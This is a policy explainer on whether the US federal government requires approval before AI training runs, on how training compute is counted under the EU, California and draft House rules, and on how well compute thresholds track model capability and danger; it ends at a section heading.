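# Federal pre-approval of AI training runs and compute thresholds in the United States

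## Permission, notification and reporting: how governments can control AI training

Governments can regulate AI before a model exists by controlling training, the long computation that produces it. The strictest control short of a ban is pre-approval, which bars a developer from starting a training run until a government body approves it. Lawmakers can exempt small projects by setting a compute threshold, the amount of computation at which a legal duty begins. The United States has no federal pre-approval rule for training. Congress could create one for the largest runs. It could also forbid federal agencies from requiring approval for runs below a stated size.

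Suppose a company has rented a data centre and plans to start training a large language model on 1 March 2027. The run will take about three months and use 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. That is three times the threshold that US bills and state laws usually use to define a "frontier" model. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires the company to get permission for the run or even to tell the government about it.

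### What a training run is, and why governments count computation

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers choose the network's structure and starting weights, then run enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of specialised chips. At each step, the software compares the model's predictions with the real data and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers call this stage pre-training. They then train the model further to make it better at particular tasks or more useful in conversation. Laws differ on whether the computation used in this later training counts towards a compute threshold.

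*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives several reasons for governments to consider how many operations a training run takes. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and some capabilities are dangerous. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, which costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Developers can also estimate the amount of compute before the run, and others can verify it afterwards.

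For pre-approval, the most important property of compute is that it can be estimated before training starts, when there is no model to test. An official deciding whether to allow a run can consider the company's plans, its security, its past conduct and the size of the run. Size is the easiest of these to write into a statute. However, the article concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, because compute is a rough proxy for danger and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. That conclusion supports requiring reports and evaluations, but requiring a licence needs a further argument.

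### From no duty to prohibition

Between leaving the company alone and forbidding the run there are several intermediate controls, and political debate tends to lump them together as "regulation". Applied to the March run, they look like this:

| Control | What the company must do | Can the run start on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing specific to AI training | Yes |
| Record-keeping | Log the computation and keep test results, in case an official asks for them | Yes |
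| Reporting | Send an agency set information, such as test results, once or at intervals | Yes |
| Notification | Tell an agency about the run before it starts | Yes, without waiting for an answer |
| Notification with a waiting period | Tell the agency, then hold off for a fixed time, say 30 days | Yes, if the company filed by 30 January and the agency has not used any power it has to object |
| Pre-approval | Apply and wait for a decision | Only if the agency has approved |
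| Prohibition | Cancel the run, or shrink it below the legal limit | No |

A compute threshold can be used to require permission, notification or reporting. The same 10^26 figure might trigger a reporting duty under one law and a licensing requirement under another, so the threshold alone doesn't show what a law requires. Existing American laws are among the milder kinds. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a compute threshold to trigger reporting, until President Trump revoked it.

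Pre-approval and notification with a waiting period can both delay a training run, but they differ when the agency does nothing. If the agency is short of staff and never reads the company's filing, a waiting-period rule still lets the company start once the period ends. Under pre-approval, the company cannot start until the agency approves the run, so a backlog has the effect of a ban for as long as it lasts.

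The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, identified the weakness of the waiting-period design in a proposal about model releases. Under that proposal, the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate a model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead once a deadline passed. How much the rule constrains developers therefore depends on how many evaluations CAISI can finish. OpenAI favours a similar arrangement. It proposed mandatory federal evaluations but did not want regulators to decide whether a model may be released, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

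Federal drug law combines notification and permission. A company may begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after filing its plans with the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency orders a hold. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A waiting period can constrain companies if the agency has the power to object and its staff have time to read the file.

Delay costs money as well. If the company in the example pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips (illustrative round figures), an idle month costs it $144 million. It would presumably file early or use the chips for something else while it waits. A company can plan for a wait of known length much more easily than for an open-ended one.

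Governments can require pre-approval for a lab to do a certain kind of AI work, rather than for each training run. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one such bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to grant AI labs permits to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Some politicians want to go further. Wilkins quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's call for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The difference between licensing and a ban depends partly on how the agency applies the law, since a licensing law prohibits work without a permit, and an agency that never grants permits has banned the work.

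### Training, release, use and export

When the company finishes its run at the end of May, it has a model that it can test, use internally, offer to customers or send abroad. A government can regulate any of those steps without regulating training, and the US government did much of this in 2026. OpenAI said on 26 June that only customers approved by the Trump administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it was limiting the release at the administration's request (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them.

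*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the government's step against Anthropic as a letter from the Commerce Department requiring export licences for the models. The two accounts probably concern the same action, because US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Either way, the government was restricting who could use models that Anthropic had already trained.

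Observers disagree about what to call the resulting practice. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, July 2026). Conner (2026), in the *Lawfare* article *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. Similarly, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol does look like pre-approval, since customers could not get the model without the administration's approval. However, the requirement covered only access to a finished model, and companies did not have to apply for permission to train one.

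People disagree about whether governments should intervene at training or at release. Evaluators can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, whereas before training they have only a plan and an estimate of compute. But a finished model can do harm before its release if thieves copy the weights or the developer uses it internally, where a rule about public release would not apply.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, is meant to close that gap. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so this power could limit the size of a training run without requiring licences.

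### Statute, executive order and agency rule

The federal government's power to impose any of these controls depends on which part of the government is acting and under what authority. A statute is a law that Congress passes with the president's signature or over a veto. It binds companies, agencies and the president until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can put new duties on a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it in a day. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

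Agencies such as the Commerce Department issue rules, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A valid rule binds companies much as a statute does. But an agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and a court can set aside a rule that goes beyond them. A federal official who wanted to refuse permission for the March run would therefore have to cite a statute that grants that power.

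The consultancy EY concluded in a note on the president's June 2026 order that mandatory preclearance of models would probably need legislation, except where the government sets terms as a buyer. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) went further, saying that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That is slightly too strong, because Congress granted the Commerce Department its export powers years ago, and in June they seem to have been enough to take two models off the market. But nobody has yet pointed to an equally direct power over a training run inside the United States.

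Officials can also ask for things they have no power to require. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it still told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force cannot legally penalize a lab that refuses, but a lab might well comply because it saw in June what other parts of the government could do.

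### The position in December 2026

No federal statute, executive order or agency rule requires a company to obtain approval before it trains an AI model, however much compute it uses. The government's review of new models is formally voluntary and focuses on release. Under the White House's June order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They may also ask during development whether a model will fall into that class. The Congressional Research Service identifies a gap in this review, which is that a major developer can decline to take part. Conner reported that the administration had not published the framework for the review by mid-October. CAISI tests models under separate agreements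 with developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Six companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. The six have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that these pledges remain voluntary.

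Congress could turn part of this absence of regulation into a legal guarantee by forbidding federal agencies to require pre-approval for training runs below a stated amount of compute. A similar-sounding sentence in the June order provides only that one section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Any president could delete that sentence, whereas a statutory bar would hold until Congress repealed it. Such a bar is hypothetical for now, and the three frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all give the federal government more power over AI models.

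## How the computation in a training run is counted

If Congress protected training runs below a stated amount of compute, the law would also need a clear rule for counting that compute. Two engineers can count the compute in the same run and get totals that differ by a third, or occasionally by a factor of ten, without either making an arithmetic mistake. For a run near the threshold, that difference would determine whether the protection applies.

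### Operations and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would correspond to the car's speed.

Writers often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second, partly because "FLOPs" usually means the total and "FLOPS" the speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, gives the threshold in California's frontier-AI law as 10^26 "FLOPS" but evidently means a total. A reader who took the unit literally would think the law applied only to a computer as fast as 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

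Some legal texts use both total operations and operations per second on purpose. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that President Biden's 2023 order used the same speed for its cluster reporting rule. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

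A speed limit therefore also limits how soon anyone can reach a given total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists one that would prohibit both training above 10^27 FLOP and computing faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. A developer computing at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

### Counting from the model

A developer that knows the size of its model and of its training data can calculate the compute directly. The model's size is its number of parameters, which are mostly the weights that training adjusts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is:

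**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from following one weight while the model processes one token:

- In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. It multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations.
- In the backward pass, the software traces the prediction error back through the network. It calculates how the error depends on the weight, and also how it depends on the incoming number, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes four more operations.

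Updating the weights adds very little computation, because the software does it once per batch of perhaps millions of tokens. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) gives a figure consistent with this rule, 2.18 × 10^20 FLOP for running a 70-billion-parameter model over 1.56 billion tokens.

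Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test, because the company published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives the same total. It is nearly four times the EU's 10^25 threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 that American laws use. Meta had reached that level by July 2024, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is wrong to put 10^26 "several orders of magnitude" above current models. The company in the earlier example could reach its planned 3 × 10^26 FLOP by training a dense model of one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens.

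Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, because the rest aren't used to process that token. Trinity Large, an open model compared in *UberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

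The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute under the EU AI Act, make this mistake easy because they define the formula's parameter term as the total number of parameters. They offer the formula only for "some dense" models, but a hurried reader could miss that.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model. It multiplies four quantities:

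**training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and one another.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips and reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. The Commission puts an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 70 days of use (about 6.05 million seconds) gives:

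16,384 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The 70-day figure is rounded and assumes uninterrupted running. The run presumably took longer, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage and faulty chips alone interrupted training 148 times.

With 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation, a developer performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run reaches 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. If the company in the example used such a cluster from 1 March, its run would pass the American threshold around 30 March and reach about 3.1 × 10^26 operations after 90 days.

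### Why the two counts disagree

The two results for Llama agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because Meta reported "model FLOPs utilization", which compares the operations that the model's design requires with the chips' peak speed. A developer that measured every operation its chips performed could get a higher total.

The most common reason is recomputation. Storing the intermediate results of the forward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again during the backward pass. The repeated forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the factor from 6 to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, that uses 8. With that factor, Llama's total would be 5.1 × 10^25 operations, but Meta did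 not use recomputation when it trained on 8,192-token sequences.

Long texts cause a different error because the factor of 6 leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's dimensions, attention adds about 4% to the count when texts are 8,192 tokens long. At 131,072 tokens, the length Meta used in a later stage of training, it adds about two-thirds.

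A bad guess about utilisation can matter more than either. The Commission's guidelines estimate that an unidentified one-billion-parameter model, "Model H", took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours of H100 use and an assumed 50% utilisation. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP from parameters and tokens. If it is the same model, the two methods differ by a factor of 12. Perhaps the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the logged hours included other work. The difference also matters legally, because the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", and the two estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure.

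### What a law has to decide

Whatever the counting method, there is no agreed standard for which computation belongs to the run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and everything after pre-training.

Section 101 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, defines a frontier model. The definition closely resembles the one in the state law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

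| Computation | House draft, section 101 | SB 53 | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Need not count if only people learned from them |
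| Training of models later merged into one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training of the "parent" of a distilled model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Low-precision arithmetic | No special rule | No special rule | Counts the same as high-precision arithmetic |
| Integer arithmetic | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned; the threshold is in floating-point operations |
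| Changes by another company | Unclear | Probably count towards the model's total | Other company takes on duties above one-third of the original compute |

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It uses the same kind of arithmetic as pre-training, so if a law ignored it, a developer could stop pre-training just below the threshold and continue training the model as fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) says Biden's order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The paper proposes counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. It estimates that a developer needs about 14.4% more compute to reduce a model's error by 2%, which it treats as the smallest reliable improvement.

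This rule would spare regulators from tracking tens of thousands of lightly modified models. But a developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would pass 10^26 without triggering the law, because the fine-tuning took only 13% as much computation as the pre-training. The House draft and SB 53 avoid this by counting all of the developer's fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute. The American texts count "computing for" reinforcement learning, a phrase that most naturally includes generating the attempts. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train a separate scoring model.

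Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. At two operations per parameter per token, a 400-billion-parameter model uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to write 15 trillion tokens, which is more than the EU threshold. The Commission counts this computation even for text the developer discards, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. It exempts the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

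The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute used in a failed experiment need not count, even if the engineers learned from it. But if the developer starts a new run with weights from an abandoned one, the abandoned run's compute does count. SB 53 and the House draft refer to "the original training run", which suggests that a separate failed run does not count, although neither definition addresses reused weights.

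**Merged models.** A developer can combine the weights of two trained models into one. If training each model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission would count 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the merged model. Under the American texts, the developer could argue that neither original run reached the threshold.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite evidence that the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. New York's rule is stricter. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*, the RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covers models distilled from a model above the threshold, while SB 53 does not address distillation.

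One version of the RAISE Act also requires the training compute to have cost more than $100 million, so coverage depends on prices. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation costs about $140 million. At $1.40, the same run costs $98 million and falls outside the definition.

Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Under the Commission's rule, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, so a developer that lowers precision reaches the threshold sooner without reducing its total operation count. The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot escape the law by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

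**Changes by another company.** Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^24 of its own. SB 53 counts both the original run and modifications the developer applies "to a preceding foundation model", so the result is probably a frontier model. But the company may not be a "frontier developer", because that term covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and this company used only a twentieth of that amount.

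The House draft counts modifications by "the developer of such model" but does not explain who that is once a second company has changed the weights. The count includes any "substantial modification", which the draft defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed. This definition is circular, because the count is used to determine whether a model is a frontier model. One of the draft's examples of a substantial modification is releasing the weights, which requires no training compute.

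Numerical rules for companies that modify models are easier to apply. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a company takes on a provider's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold. California's SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California Assembly analysis.

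None of these texts counts the computation that customers use when they run the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed existing threshold laws, found none that imposes a duty based on it.

### A run whose status depends on the rule

Pre-training a hypothetical dense model with 800 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Recomputing intermediate results throughout pre-training adds another 2.7 × 10^25. The developer also uses 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and had previously used 1.2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data.

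| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Also private synthetic data | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Also recomputation | 1.34 × 10^26 | Yes |

The second row counts everything that SB 53 and the House draft expressly list, and it puts the developer just below the threshold. An official could still argue for the third row, because both texts use the word "includes" before the listed items, and in legal drafting that word often introduces examples rather than a complete list. If Congress used the same wording in a law protecting runs below 10^26, the developer would argue for the narrow count and an agency that wanted to require approval would argue for the broad one. Under the Commission's rules, the third row would be the correct count, since they include private synthetic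 data and exclude recomputation.

### Who measures, and when

A duty that applies before training has to use a forecast of the run's compute. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate reaches the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If it doesn't, they should keep monitoring their compute use, because they may extend a run or use more compute than planned for reinforcement learning.

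The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported number. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The definitions in SB 53 and the House draft contain no margin of error.

The American texts also treat unfinished runs differently. Both cover a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 2 March, the company in the example will have performed only a few percent of that number. SB 53 still covers the company because it counts the compute that the developer "intends to use". The House draft has no such phrase, so the company could argue that it doesn't become a frontier developer until the end of the month.

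Once training is under way, the best evidence of the compute used is the developer's own records of chip-hours and tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, however, that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that a developer has disclosed all its relevant runs. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether developers can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify the result.

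Outsiders can repeat the Llama calculation because Meta published the number of parameters and tokens. If a developer publishes neither figure, they have to estimate the total from the size of its data centre, the length of the run and a guess at the utilisation. If they knew that the company in the example used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, and assumed utilisation of between 30% and 50%, they would estimate between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a range entirely above the American threshold. If the run had lasted 30 days, the same assumptions would give between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders would need the company's records to know whether the run exceeded the threshold.

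## How a threshold is chosen and how well it tracks danger

Even when a run's operations can be counted exactly, lawmakers must still decide where to set the legal threshold. They have mostly chosen round powers of ten close to the number of operations used to train the largest models of the day. Developers have since learned to get more capability from each operation, and more of them can afford large runs. A threshold that separated the most capable models from the rest in 2023 no longer does so reliably.

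### Where 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 came from

When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, its general threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied to no known model. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then about the largest publicly known model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold was nearly five times higher. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra soon followed at about 5 × 10^25. The first model in the database to exceed the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

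The figure may have been chosen to catch only the next generation of models, but this is an inference. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn found that neither the US nor the EU explained in any detail why it chose its number, and that the order's figures were meant to be temporary. California and New York later copied 10^26 into statutes.

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, just below the compute used to train the best models of 2023, including GPT-4. The European Commission's stated reason is that the capabilities of models above the threshold are "not yet well enough understood". This reason should weaken as regulators gain experience with models of that size.

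Biden's order applied the lowest figure, 10^23, to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, on the theory that a small specialised model might help someone make a pathogen. A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, requires investors to notify the department of certain deals involving models above 10^23. It prohibits certain deals involving models above 10^25, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

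Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, compare thresholds by their position relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable current models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises their reasoning. A threshold above the frontier covers only models with new abilities that are hard to predict. A threshold at the frontier also covers the most capable current models, which may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious option, but it may burden developers needlessly. The paper put these three positions at 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP in early 2025. By that September, the largest known training run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), so the frontier had passed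 the 10^26 threshold within months, without any change in the law.

People who agree that very large training runs are dangerous still disagree widely about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight treaty proposals, four of which name a level at which training should be prohibited. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27. This thousandfold spread suggests that nobody has derived the threshold from a measurement of danger.

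The other consideration is how much a training run at the threshold costs, because a high cost keeps universities and small firms outside the rule. Like the earlier examples, the table assumes H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Threshold | Main uses | Known models above it, spring to mid-2025 | Chip rental for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Biological models in Biden's order; notification under the Treasury rule | At least 324 | $140,000 |
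| 10^25 | "Systemic risk" in the EU; prohibition under the Treasury rule | 33, and possibly 22 more | $14 million |
| 10^26 | Biden's order; California and New York laws | 2 | $140 million |
| 10^27 | Prohibition in two treaty proposals | None | $1.4 billion |

These rental figures are rough, but they fit the little that developers have disclosed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at these prices.

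A company that owns its chips can pay less. Epoch AI put the purchase price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of server and network costs. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $0.68 to $1.37 an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $48 million to $96 million before electricity. Epoch also expects computation per dollar to grow by about 1.3 times a year. If that continues, the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP run will fall from $140 million to $64 million in three years.

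A well-funded company can afford any of these sums. As of mid-2025, the models trained with more than 10^25 operations included some from Mistral, a French start-up, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

### How many models are above each line

Two groups forecast in spring 2025 how quickly these numbers would grow. Epoch AI projected spending on the largest run, the length of that run and the price of chips, and assumed that smaller runs would follow the historical distribution of sizes. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from total AI computation, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training publicly released models and divided that share among models of different sizes.

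Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its more extreme scenarios for 2030 ranged from about 60 to about 500. Kumar and Manning expected 81 models above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306) by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are broadly similar, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both extrapolate from Epoch's database.

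There are signs that the forecast for early 2027 was too high. It assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that fewer came out in 2025 than in 2024. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had widely overestimated the size of the company's runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his statement in detail.

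No public count for late 2026 can answer the question. The AI Index also found that the most capable models are the least transparent, and companies usually keep their compute totals secret from competitors. Neither forecast includes models that a company uses only internally.

Developers are staying below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP even though they have enough chips to pass it. In December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). That is over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to pass the threshold in about a week. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the threshold in about 15 hours.

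### What compute predicts

A compute threshold is useful only if training compute correlates with what a model can do, however easy compute is to estimate and check.

Compute is most closely related to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, with diminishing returns. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reducing error by 2% takes 14.4% more compute. If that ratio held over a wider range, ten times the compute would reduce error by about 29%.

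Loss is abstract, however, and legislators care about abilities. Epoch AI has indirectly tested how training compute relates to abilities. It took models with known training compute and fitted a curve relating compute to scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then it hid one model's compute at a time, estimated it from the scores and compared the estimate with the true figure. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The models' compute varied by a factor of more than 50, so the scores did help predict how much compute each developer had used.

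An average error of 2.2 is small enough to tell GPT-3 from GPT-4 but large for a legal boundary. Epoch also restricted the comparison to relatively efficient models and left out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation therefore covers models of a similar kind and period, while a legal threshold has to apply to models made years apart.

Particular abilities are harder to predict than average scores. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

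If the jumps are real, they are a reason for officials to review any unusually large run, because its developer may not know what it will produce. They don't help in choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, since nobody can predict where the next jump will be.

A model's danger also depends on more than its general capability. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models probably above 10^25 includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video. These models may cause harm through deepfakes, but they are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The list included no biology models, for which Biden's order had set a separate, lower threshold. The EU and American general-purpose thresholds therefore missed every publicly known biology model.

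### How developers get more from less

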